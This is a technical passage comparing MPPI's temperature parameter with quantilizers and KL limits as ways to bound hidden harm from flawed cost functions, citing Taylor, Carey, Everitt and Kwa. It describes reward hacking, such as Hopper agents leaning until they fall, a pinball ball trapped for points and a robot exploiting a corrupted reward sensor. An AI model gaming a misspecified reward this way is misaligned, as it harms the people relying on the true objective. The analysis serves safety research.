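This is gradient descent with step size η. The matrix Σ/λ is a preconditioner. It rescales the gradient so that the step is longer in directions with more noise. For other values of η, the new centre is (1 − η)μ + η m(μ), a blend of the old plan and the MPPI average.

The prior now moves with the plan, unlike in the setting of Homburger and colleagues. Their algorithm adds a correction to the costs so that divergence is still measured from the original prior. Without that correction, each update starts from a prior centred on the last plan, so any lasting penalty on effort has to be part of S.

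Fazlyab and colleagues prove that if 0 < η < 2/L, exact updates keep lowering F until its gradient vanishes. Here L is the largest absolute difference, over all directions and all centres, between 1 and the ratio of the tilted distribution's variance to the sampling variance. The ordinary step η = 1 satisfies the bound if the allowed plans form a bounded set of diameter d and the smallest variance in Σ is at least d²/12. To meet this condition for ten actions that can each range from −1 to 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least 1.8, almost twice the largest allowed action.

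This rule requires more noise than is needed to keep F from increasing. MPPI first finds the distribution Q that minimizes the sum of expected cost and λ times KL(Q‖Gaussian) for the current centre, then chooses the centre that minimizes the divergence for that Q. Neither step can raise the sum, so an exact update with η = 1 never raises F, however small the noise. In practice, though, a finite batch gives only an estimate of the update.

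For a quadratic cost, λ acts as a step size almost literally. If q is the largest curvature of the cost and σ² the variance of the noise, then

L = σ²q / (λ + σ²q),

and one MPPI update covers that same fraction of the distance to the optimum in the steepest direction. With σ²q = 1, the update covers half the distance at λ = 1 and a tenth at λ = 9. Setting η = 1/L makes up the shortfall. Fazlyab and colleagues test this on a simulated object that moves along a line, with ten control steps and 1,000 samples per update. They vary Σ with λ held at 1, then vary λ with Σ held fixed, and each time compare η = 1 with η = 1/L. Where L is small, the longer step converges faster.

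They also vary the number of updates the planner makes before it settles on a trajectory for a simulated car driving at constant speed among obstacles. The average cost is 26.14 with one update, 23.98 with five and 23.85 with ten, while the run time grows from 16.8 to 47.8 seconds. On the numerical view, ordinary MPPI, which makes a single update, stops before the search is finished, and more updates can cut the cost by about 9%. Log-MPPI, a variant that samples from a different distribution, also lowers the cost, reaching 24.3 in 17.1 seconds. All these figures are averages over only three random seeds.

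Yi, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *CoVO-MPC*, give the clearest case in which λ has no effect on the final answer. For a quadratic cost with matrix A, they prove that with unlimited samples one update multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most

‖(2ΣA/λ + I)⁻¹‖,

which is below 1 at every positive temperature. With A = Σ = 1, the factor is one third at λ = 1 and five sixths at λ = 10. The planner needs 3 updates to cover 95% of the distance in the first case and 17 in the second, but it approaches the same plan in both. For general nonlinear systems, Yi and colleagues show that MPPI still contracts, with a bounded error. Their own algorithm chooses Σ to speed up the contraction, and it performs 43 to 54% better than standard MPPI in simulation and on a real quadrotor.

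### A separate step size on a real car

Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, derive the same blended update from mirror descent, a method for making a sequence of decisions whose costs change over time. In each round, the planner minimizes a linear approximation of its loss, multiplied by a step size γ, plus the divergence from the current distribution. An exponential loss with γ = 1 gives MPPI, and a loss that counts only plans below a cost threshold gives CEM.

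An operator can therefore limit how far the plan moves in each round by lowering the step size γ, without changing λ. Wagener and colleagues did this on a one-fifth-scale car, with λ fixed at 8. At a target speed of 11 metres per second and with only 64 samples, the car often wobbled when γ was 1. It once turned around, and it crashed in one trial. With γ = 0.6 it drove smoothly and slightly faster, at 30.3 seconds a lap instead of 31.1, because blending in the previous plan smoothed out the noise of the small batch. With 1,920 samples and a target of 9 metres per second, the plans had much less noise to smooth out, and the lower step size slowed the laps from 31.8 to 32.8 seconds.

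This supports the numerical view, because the car became safer without any change to its cost function or temperature. The gentler planner crashed less because its estimate was less noisy, but someone who saw only the drop in crashes might have credited milder optimization.

### Cooling as fast as the samples allow

If the effect of λ is an error, the planner should drive λ to zero. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) say so in *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* and ask how quickly it can be done. They bound the distance between the computed plan and the optimum by the sum of a temperature bias and a sampling error. As λ falls, the temperature bias, which Homburger and colleagues analyse, shrinks, but the sampling error tends to grow.

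Earlier methods multiply the temperature λ by the same factor, ν², after every iteration. Wang and colleagues multiply it by ν²(1 − H), where H is the entropy of the weights divided by its maximum. H equals 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when one plan has all the weight, so λ falls quickly while the weights are even and more slowly once they concentrate. If H drops below a threshold derived from the tolerated sampling error, the rule switches to a conservative fallback rate, but λ keeps falling. Σ shrinks by the same factor as λ. Wang and colleagues prove that λ reaches zero in the limit and that the plan computed from unlimited samples then converges to the optimum, under the conditions of Homburger and colleagues.

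On 50 random scenes with one to five obstacles, the adaptive rule reached an average cost of 272.7 in 4.4 iterations, while the fixed schedule, starting from the same temperature, reached 322.2 in 5.7. In a harder task, with three obstacles and a formal specification of what the trajectory must do, the median number of iterations fell from 48 to 13. The effective sample size dropped from 91% of the batch to below 0.1% within four iterations, so fewer than 3 of the 3,000 plans effectively determined the average, evidently without harming results in the simpler scenes. In a task with a narrow corridor, the adaptive rule succeeded in 22 of 100 trials and the fixed schedule in 16, a difference that could easily be chance.

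Starting at a low temperature would not speed up the search, because early iterations need wide noise to find the region around a good minimum. Jordana, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* that a very large batch makes the update nearly deterministic and so more likely to get stuck in a local minimum.

### What a fixed temperature leaves behind

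Few operators cool their planners in this way. Wagener and colleagues held both λ and Σ fixed on the car, and *STORM* (2021) notes that standard implementations on real systems generally do not update the covariance. There can be good reason to keep it fixed. In the experiments of *Inferring Smooth Control* (2022), MPPI worked poorly when it updated its covariance, because its samples quickly lost their spread.

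With λ and Σ fixed and the prior following the plan, repeated updates settle where the gradient of F, a smoothed version of S, is zero. This is generally not where S is lowest. Jordana and colleagues explain that F approaches S as the noise shrinks and approaches the plain average of S over the noise as λ grows. *A Simple and Efficient Smoothing Method for Faster Optimization and Local Exploration* (Scaman, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of smoothing as a compromise between the plain average, which is easy to compute, and the Moreau envelope, which approximates the original cost more closely.

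Smoothing favours wide basins. Suppose every action has a cost of 10 except in two regions that are far apart: a slot 0.2 wide where the cost is 0, and a trench 4 wide where the cost is 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a Gaussian centred on the slot puts 8% of its samples in the slot, and one centred on the trench puts 95% in the trench. The table gives F at the two centres.

| λ | F at the slot | F at the trench | Lower |
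|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.02 | slot |
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.05 | trench |
| 10 | 8.72 | 2.25 | trench |
| plain average | 9.20 | 2.36 | trench |

At low temperatures, F is close to the cost inside the basin plus λ log(1/p), where p is the probability that the noise lands there. The trench is 12 times as likely a target as the slot, which is worth 2.48 nats, so its extra cost of 2 is worth paying when λ is above about 0.8. (A planner that starts in one basin may never find the other. The table only ranks them.)

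MPPI with a fixed λ is therefore mild in one real respect, in that it favours plans that still work when the actions are slightly off. This is useful on a machine with imprecise actuators, but the preference is weaker than it may look. At λ = 1 the smoothed cost at the slot is 2.53, although the noise would miss the slot 92% of the time and the average cost there is 9.20. The exponential weights the rare hits far more than the misses, which is the same optimism that favoured the gamble in the previous section. Jordana and colleagues plot a cost with a narrow global minimum and a wide local one. Plain averaging makes the two about equally deep and wide, while MPPI's smoothing widens the global minimum until it nearly absorbs the local one.

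Smoothing over the noise gives much less protection against a wrong cost function. It helps if the error gives a few isolated plans a falsely low cost, because most of the noisy samples around them have correct costs. But if the cost function omits a hazard, a whole region of dangerous plans can have a low cost, and F will favour that region because it is wide. A fixed λ also doesn't keep the planner near trusted behaviour when the prior moves with the plan, since many small moves can add up to a large one. For a quadratic cost, Yi and colleagues prove convergence to the exact optimum, so the preference for wide basins doesn't change where the planner ends up.

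### Whether more computing power should lower λ

The two views imply different uses for a faster graphics processor. If λ is a setting of the search, a team with the new processor should draw more samples, which limits the sampling error at a lower temperature, and then reduce λ and Σ together as far as the hardware allows. If λ limits how far a plan may depart from the prior, the team should keep λ fixed and use the extra samples to estimate the same tilted distribution more accurately.

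The disagreement is over how far to trust the cost function and the model. The β⁴ bound, the contraction factor and the temperature bias all concern the distance to the minimizer of the planner's predicted cost. That distance is an error, and λ should be lowered, when the cost includes everything the team cares about and the model predicts it correctly. If the cost leaves something out, the theorems show only that lowering λ brings the planner closer to the minimizer of an incomplete cost.

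## The view that safety needs a quantilizer's guarantee

Suppose a racing car's planner penalizes slow laps and leaving the track, but its designers forgot to include a term for the marshals beside the track. Each plan then has a cost c that the planner doesn't compute, which is zero if the plan is harmless and positive if it passes too close to a marshal. If the fastest line runs past the marshals, lowering the temperature λ tends to raise c.

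Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) addresses this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper*, which gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples of the problem, such as measuring test scores when one cares about education.

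Taylor proposes an agent whose expected hidden cost has an upper bound. The operators can calculate this bound in advance as a multiple of the hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, even though they cannot write down c. On this view, MPPI's temperature is a safety setting only if it provides such a bound.

An older idea is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explain in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* why this doesn't limit how hard a system optimizes. If a system has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible. That plan meets the threshold, so the system would adopt it.

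### The cut-off and its ceiling

A q-quantilizer ranks plans by S and keeps the lowest-cost plans that together hold a share q of the base distribution's probability. It then draws one of them at random, in the proportions of the base. With P as the base, the probability of plan a is

Q_q(a) = P(a)/q inside the cut-off, and 0 outside it.

If the cut-off falls partway through a plan's probability, that plan gets the remaining probability. For example, the five steering plans from the first section each have a base probability of one fifth. At q = 0.5, plans A and B get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 each, and plan C gets the remaining 0.2. At q = 1, the quantilizer is the same as the base. As q approaches zero, it always picks the lowest-cost plan that the base could produce.

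The proof of the ceiling is short. No plan gets more than P(a)/q, so for any hidden cost that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q_q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) c(a) = E_P[c] / q.

The argument requires no assumptions about S or about which plans are harmful. The operators need to know only the expected hidden cost of the base.

Suppose one base plan in a thousand does harm of size 1, so the base's expected hidden cost is 0.001. A 0.1-quantilizer then has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.01, and a 0.01-quantilizer of at most 0.1. The worst case occurs when every harmful plan ranks within the top fraction that the quantilizer draws from. Harmful plans hold 0.1% of the base's probability, so if they all rank in the best 1%, they make up a tenth of what the 0.01-quantilizer draws from. If harm is unrelated to rank, the expected hidden cost stays at 0.001.

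The last column of the table shows what the operators gain in return, if S has a normal distribution under the base.

| q | Largest density ratio | Ceiling on hidden cost | Average reduction in S (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.37 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the ceiling by ten but improves the stated cost by less than the previous cut did. Best-of-N selection, which draws N candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, also has diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that when rewards are normally distributed, even a perfect judge gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations by choosing among N candidates.

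Building a quantilizer takes little more than sampling. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, suggests training a policy that one believes to be safe, sampling from it, and rejecting samples whose value falls below the cut-off. The bound on each plan's probability also holds for a finite batch. If the planner draws N plans from the base distribution P and executes one of the best K at random, each draw is plan a with probability P(a), and the planner picks that draw with probability at most 1/K. It therefore executes a with probability at most (N/K)P(a). The car of Williams and colleagues sampled 1,200 trajectories at a time, so executing one of the best 12 at random would keep every density ratio, relative to the sampling distribution, at or below 100.

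### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proves that no other rule gets a lower expected S for the same worst-case ceiling when the operators know only that the base's expected hidden cost is at most k. To see why, suppose an adversary chooses c after seeing the rule. The adversary puts all the hidden cost on the plan whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor, t, setting c = k/P(a) for that plan and zero for the rest. The base's expected hidden cost is then exactly k, and the rule's is tk. With k = 0.001, a plan that the base picks one time in a million can have a hidden cost of 1,000, and a maximizer that always picks it incurs the full 1,000.

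A rule with a ceiling of k/q must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer achieves the lowest expected S under that cap because it starts with the lowest-cost plans and gives each as much probability as the cap allows, until no probability is left. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer for the five steering plans has an expected stated cost of 10.8. A distribution that gives plan A a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.15 has the same largest ratio, 2, but an expected stated cost of 12.7.

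The theorem depends heavily on the operators knowing little about how harm varies between plans. Its adversary can make one plan disastrous and an almost identical plan harmless, but a car that passes a marshal ten centimetres further away is usually about as dangerous as before. If operators know that harm varies smoothly from plan to plan, or that it can't exceed some size, another rule may do better. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a proposal for choosing q, argues that almost every way of regularizing an agent, including a penalty on KL divergence, is optimal against some adversary. If so, optimality alone isn't a reason to prefer the quantilizer, and the choice depends on which errors the operators expect.

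The guarantee also requires that the hidden cost never be negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers hidden effects that can be good as well as bad. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee if hidden harm is unlimited and hidden benefit has a known maximum. If harm has a known maximum and benefit doesn't, either imitating the base or maximizing the stated reward has a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitating the base exactly has any guarantee.

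The difficulty appears with just two plans, each with a base probability of one half. One has a hidden benefit of 100 and the other a hidden harm of 100, so the base's average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful plan has the lower stated cost, a 0.5-quantilizer always picks it and causes a harm of 100, even though twice the base's average is still zero. MIRI lists among the known weaknesses of quantilizers that they behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

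### Dependence on the base

The ceiling is a multiple of the base distribution's hidden cost, so it gives no useful protection when that cost is large. Taylor and colleagues call the choice of base the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from the base has to be safe, and a random draw from its best 1% has to be likely to do the job. The usual candidate is a model of what a person would do, rather than the set of all possible strategies, whose best fraction would consist mostly of strong maximizers.

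Quantilizing works well when the base distribution rarely produces the outputs that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with three outputs, whose base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximizer always produces the third output and so averages 0.4, while the base averages 0.74. A 0.5-quantilizer produces the third output only 4% of the time and averages 0.88. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer produces it 20% of the time and averages 0.80, and at q = 0.02 it always produces it, as the maximizer does.

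If the error is common under the base, staying close to the base helps much less. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes the effect of optimization exactly for five outputs and two faulty scores. The base has a true reward of 0.31. With one score, stronger optimization first raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, so stopping early helps. With the other, the true reward falls from the start. Even when selection was confined to a limited family of policies near the base, the selected policy had a true reward of 0.04 and a score of 0.87.

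Rare disasters are a harder case, because a q-quantilizer can be up to 1/q times as likely to cause one as the base distribution, however small the base's risk is. If one base plan in a million ends in disaster, a 0.001-quantilizer may cause up to one disaster per thousand decisions. The risk accumulates over repeated decisions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, assuming independent costs, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy.

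One reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* worries that a superintelligent system could generate thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan and crowd the top of the ranking. The reply is that the system only chooses among candidates that come from the base. The inequality also holds for groups of plans, so a thousand variants together are at most 1/q times as likely as they were under the base. This defence fails if the system can influence the base.

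The same arithmetic applies to delegation. A satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to pass a threshold. A quantilizer may also do so, but at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* says this danger remains and suggests an extra penalty on plans that gain a lot of power.

### Carey's test

Carey tried quantilization on three simulated tasks whose stated reward was deliberately wrong. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to a finish line quickly, but it is rewarded for being further right, so a maximizer parks on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, a robot should move forward without falling, but it is rewarded for leaning forward, so a maximizer leans until it falls over. In Video Pinball, a maximizer traps the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and scores points in a way the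 designer does not want.

Carey used recordings of people doing the tasks as the base distribution. A neural network learned to imitate either all the recordings or only the share q with the highest stated reward. The quantilizers had a better true score than the maximizers in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the recordings, quantilizing did substantially better in Hopper at q = 0.01 and made little difference at larger values of q. It did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

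This is awkward for the theory, because Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the guarantee applies. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only a sample of the base distribution and that the networks only approximated the quantilized distribution. The samples were small, with 901 recordings for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. At q = 0.01 that leaves about 9, 38 and 4 recordings to learn from, which may be part of the reason only Hopper benefited. The guarantee puts a ceiling on hidden cost, and a quantilizer can stay under it without getting a better total score than the base.

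### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had earlier studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, water from a shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reward just by standing there. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

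Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and that for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward above δ. Set δ = 1 − √f. Good states then fill at least a fraction √f of the whole, so corrupt ones make up at most about √f of the list. The agent lands on an honest state with probability at least 1 − √f and earns at least 1 − √f there. Its average loss, compared with the best possible policy, is therefore at most

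1 − (1 − √f)².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound on the quantilizer's regret is about 0.06, while an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose almost all the true reward. But the bound depends on generous assumptions. Good states must be plentiful, and the agent must be able to stay in any state it chooses, which Everitt and colleagues admit is typically untrue outside toy problems.

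They also ran a small simulation on a grid of tiles. Goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action and nearly always takes the one with the highest estimate. The softmax agent chooses actions with exponential weights, much as MPPI weights its plans. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

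| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers' true reward varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

The softmax row may not be evidence against exponential weights, because an example from Everitt and colleagues suggests another cause. In the example, one action leads to an honest state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. Softmax spreads its choice over actions, so it usually ends up in the corrupt state at any temperature. Their quantilizer spreads its choice over states, so it picks each state half the time. A quantilizer that ranked the actions would fail just as softmax does. Softmax and their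 quantilizer have different bases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cut-off from the effect of the base.

### Deriving q from the quality of the objective

An operator who sets q by hand will be tempted to keep lowering it, because each small step improves performance and does little visible harm. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* warns that the operator may notice the threshold only after crossing it. The proposal itself derives q from evidence about how closely the stated objective matches the true one.

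In the simplest case, which goes back to Taylor, the operators know that S understates the true cost by at most k on average over base plans. The quantilizer's expected true cost is then at most E_Q[S] + k/q, and they can pick the q that minimizes this sum. The sums for the five steering plans are below, with the lowest in each row in bold.

| Average error k | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 | q = 1 |
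|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **10.5** | 10.8 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | **11.8** | 11.8 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 15.5 | **14.3** | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 35.5 | 27.7 | 24.5 | **23.6** |

In the second row, q = 0.4 is best by less than 0.1. The planner should always take plan A when the cost function is nearly accurate and follow the base distribution when it is very poor.

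*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* then replaces k with a machine-learning-style bound. The agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, and held-out data limit its average log loss on base plans. This loss is higher when the agent gives less probability to the plans' true utility. The paper also defines q for any distribution made by multiplying each plan's base probability by a weight L and normalizing. Here q is the average of L under the base divided by the maximum of L. The 1/q inequality still holds, so it limits how much the loss can grow as the planner moves away from the base. The planner then chooses the distribution over plans with the best worst-case utility within that limit.

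The solution is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also drops the very top plans, where the utility estimate is too noisy. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* similarly suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth. Both choices have a largest density ratio of 10, but the top tenth has the lower stated cost, so skipping the top is worthwhile only if the operators have reason to think errors concentrate there. The *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* describes a 2023 project that explored further variations on the quantilizer.

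Deriving q this way replaces the difficulty of choosing q with the difficulty of measuring k. A disaster with a cost of one million that occurs in one base plan in a million adds 1 to k, enough to change the best q in the table. A thousand test runs would miss it 99.9% of the time.

### Where the three views disagree

A quantilizer caps the largest density ratio, while λ penalizes the average logarithm of that ratio. Taylor's bound applies to one plan drawn at random, but MPPI executes an average of many. The bound also requires a base that has been shown to be safe, and MPPI's prior is usually Gaussian noise around its last plan. MPPI makes a series of decisions that build on one another, and the bound covers only a single decision. With a learned model, prediction errors can make S wrong, and it is disputed whether a higher λ protects against this or only makes the search less accurate.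 The views also differ on whether the performance lost to a high λ brings any benefit. It may improve safety if λ limits harm, but it is wasted if λ is only a setting of the search.

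## Whether exponential weighting limits harm as a quantilizer does

Taylor's ceiling on hidden cost follows from the quantilizer's cap of 1/q on every density ratio, so any planner with such a cap has a similar ceiling. Exponential weighting has such a cap in some problems but not in others, even at the same λ.

The comparison is simplest for a single planning pass with a fixed prior P, where the planner draws one plan from the tilted distribution Q and executes it. For now, this leaves out MPPI's averaging of plans and its moving prior.

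### The effective quantile

Under Q, a plan with cost S is exp(−S/λ)/Z times as likely as under P. This ratio is largest for the cheapest plan, whose cost is S_min. Dividing numerator and denominator by exp(−S_min/λ) gives

largest density ratio = 1 / E_P[exp(−(S − S_min)/λ)].

A q-quantilizer's largest ratio is 1/q, so the expectation in the denominator corresponds to q and can be called the effective quantile. If it is 0.01, the expected hidden cost is at most 100 times that of the prior, the same bound as for a 0.01-quantilizer.

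For the five steering plans, the effective quantile is 0.30 at λ = 1 and 0.74 at λ = 10, so the largest ratios are 3.3 and 1.4. Ortega and colleagues' agent needed the same numbers of draws on average, because its acceptance rate is the effective quantile.

In Carey's statement of Taylor's optimality result, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than the quantilizer whose q equals the rule's effective quantile. For the five plans at λ = 1, the tilt has an expected stated cost of 10.45, and a quantilizer with the same cap has a lower one, 10.34. At λ = 10 the expected costs are 12.5 for the tilt and 11.8 for the quantilizer.

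If the costs span a range R, then S − S_min is never more than R, and the effective quantile is at least exp(−R/λ). An operator who knows R can therefore guarantee an effective quantile of at least q by setting

λ ≥ R / log(1/q).

For q = 0.01, λ has to be at least 0.22R. This rule can be far more cautious than necessary. When plans D and E incur the collision penalty of 1,000, the range is 1,010 and the rule requires a temperature of about 219, at which the planner gives plans A and C nearly equal weight. At λ = 10 the largest ratio in that scene is only 1.8, because three of the five plans still have similarly low costs.

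The ratio depends on how much of the prior's probability lies near the lowest cost. With λ = 1 and costs between 0 and 10, the largest ratio is 2 if half the plans cost 0 and half cost 10. If the costs are spread evenly, it is 10. If one plan in a million costs 0 and all the others cost 10, it is about 21,600. The last case is worrying because a mistake in the cost function or the model might produce a rare plan that looks far better than everything else.

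An operator can estimate the largest ratio from a batch of M plans by multiplying the largest weight by M. For the five plans, this gives 5 × 0.662, or 3.3. With a real prior, this estimate tends to be too low because the batch may miss the lowest-cost plans, which have the highest ratios.

If costs have no lower bound under the prior, the ratio has no maximum and the effective quantile is zero at every temperature.

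### Normally distributed costs

Suppose costs under the prior are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Multiplying a normal density by an exponential gives another normal density with the same standard deviation, so the weighting shifts the distribution towards lower cost by s²/λ. The KL divergence from the prior is s²/(2λ²). At λ = s/3, the mean cost falls by 3s and the divergence is 4.5 nats.

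A quantilizer's divergence is log(1/q), which is also 4.5 nats when q is about 0.011. Its largest density ratio is then 90, and its mean cost falls by about 2.6s. The tilt lowers the mean stated cost further, because no distribution with the same divergence has a lower expected cost. The table compares how often each rule selects plans with costs far below average.

| Cheaper than average by more than | Prior | Tilt, λ = s/3 | Quantilizer, q = 0.011 |
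|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 2.3% | 84% | 100% |
| 3s | 0.13% | 50% | 12% |
| 4s | 0.0032% | 16% | 0.29% |
| 5s | 0.000029% | 2.3% | 0.0026% |

Under the prior, about one plan in 3.5 million is more than 5s better than average. The tilt picks such a plan roughly once in 44 decisions, and the quantilizer once in 39,000.

A plan whose cost is x standard deviations below average has a density ratio of exp(3x − 4.5) under the tilt. The ratio is 90 at x = 3, about 36,000 at x = 5 and about 730,000 at x = 6. The quantilizer's ratio is 90 for every plan inside its cut-off, however low its cost looks. Both rules have the same average log ratio, but the tilt mixes low ratios with very high ones, and half of its draws have a ratio above 90.

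Matching the two rules by improvement in mean cost, instead of by divergence, hardly changes the result. Matching by divergence might seem to favour the quantilizer because it leaves the quantilizer with a worse stated cost. To improve the mean cost by 3s, a quantilizer needs q of about 0.0035, which raises its cap to about 280. It then selects plans beyond 5s about 0.008% of the time, still far below the 2.3% for exponential weighting.

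In the top row of the table, though, the tilt is safer. If the harmful plans are the lowest-cost 2.3% under the prior, the quantilizer always picks one and the tilt sometimes doesn't. At the same divergence, the quantilizer in this comparison is safer only when the harmful plans have a prior probability below about 1 in 125. Above that, the tilt is slightly safer.

Actual cost functions usually have a minimum, often zero. Suppose costs are normal except that nothing in the prior is more than 5s better than average. The largest ratio at λ = s/3 is then about 37,000, which is finite but not much of a safeguard. To lower it to 100, the operator has to raise λ to about s, which reduces the improvement in mean cost to about 1.0s. A quantilizer with the same cap of 100 improves mean cost by 2.7s.

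### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

A planner with no cap on its density ratio still has a finite divergence from its prior in the normal case, and that is worth something. The guarantee comes from the free energy. No distribution can make expected cost plus λ times the divergence lower than −λ log Z. Put −c in place of the cost and 1/θ in place of λ, and this becomes a ceiling on hidden cost:

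E_Q[c] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(θc)]) / θ, for every θ > 0.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives an equivalent form and shows that equality holds only for an exponential tilt. The worst case for a given divergence is therefore a planner that tilts the prior towards c, which happens when the cost it assigns to plans falls in proportion to the harm they do.

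If c has a normal distribution under the prior with standard deviation σ, the best choice of θ gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] + σ√(2 KL(Q‖P)).

At 4.5 nats, the expected hidden cost can rise by at most three standard deviations. This bound may be all an operator needs for moderate, common kinds of harm, such as tyre wear.

A KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee when harm is bounded but rare. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses Pinsker's inequality for quantities between 0 and some maximum H. This inequality limits the increase in the expected value to H√(KL/2), which at 4.5 nats is 1.5H, more than the maximum. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a somewhat tighter limit, but a distribution 4.5 nats from the prior can still give a one-in-a-million disaster a probability of 37%. A density-ratio cap of 90 limits that probability to 0.009%.

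An operator could try to get the same protection by keeping the divergence very small. To guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster stays below one in a thousand, the operator must keep the divergence under 0.006 nats. If costs are normally distributed, that improves the mean by at most 0.11 standard deviations. A 0.001-quantilizer gives the same guarantee and improves the mean by 3.4 standard deviations.

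For the bound to be finite, E_P[exp(θc)] must also be finite for some positive θ. The probability of a large hidden cost must therefore fall at least exponentially with its size, a property called a light tail. If the tail is heavy, the right-hand side is infinite for every positive θ.

### Heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with a heavy tail the failure is real and not just the result of a weak inequality. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are distributions arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence with arbitrarily large means. To construct one, they pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is now a constant. Because the values in that tail are all above t, the mean rises by at least about c, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

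For example, suppose the hidden cost exceeds any t above 1 with probability 1/t², so its mean is 2. Plans with hidden costs above one million then have a prior probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the expected hidden cost from 2 to about 2,000, with a divergence from the prior of 0.02 nats. The density ratio for those plans is a billion. If the ratio were capped at 90, the expected hidden cost could not exceed 90 times its prior mean, or 180. Taylor's inequality gives this bound whenever the mean is finite.

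Kwa and colleagues study training language models on human feedback, where a learned reward U is the sum of the true utility V and an error X. A penalty on divergence from a base model is meant to keep the error from causing harm. They give results for two ways of optimizing U.

| How U is optimized | Tails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within a KL limit | U heavy | Some policies have unlimited reward, a divergence near zero and no more utility than the base model |
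| Within a KL limit | U light | The gain in average reward is bounded and vanishes with the divergence |
| With a KL penalty that falls to zero | X and V light, independent | True utility grows without limit |
| By keeping only outputs with U above a threshold | X heavier than V, independent | True utility returns to the base average as the threshold rises |
| By keeping only outputs with U above a threshold | X very light, independent | True utility grows without limit |

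(The results in which utility grows without limit also require that V have no upper bound.)

A quantilizer keeps only outputs above a threshold. When errors are heavy-tailed, lowering q far enough therefore eliminates its benefit too, because almost every output above the threshold scored that high because of error. The cap on the quantilizer's density ratio limits hidden harm but doesn't ensure that the search achieves anything.

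Without the independence condition, an operator could confirm that the errors are unbiased and light-tailed and still gain almost no utility from strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the utility V has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every value of V. Yet outputs with a very high U nearly all come from the middle range, where the error can inflate U, and their average utility approaches zero, the same as the base distribution's.

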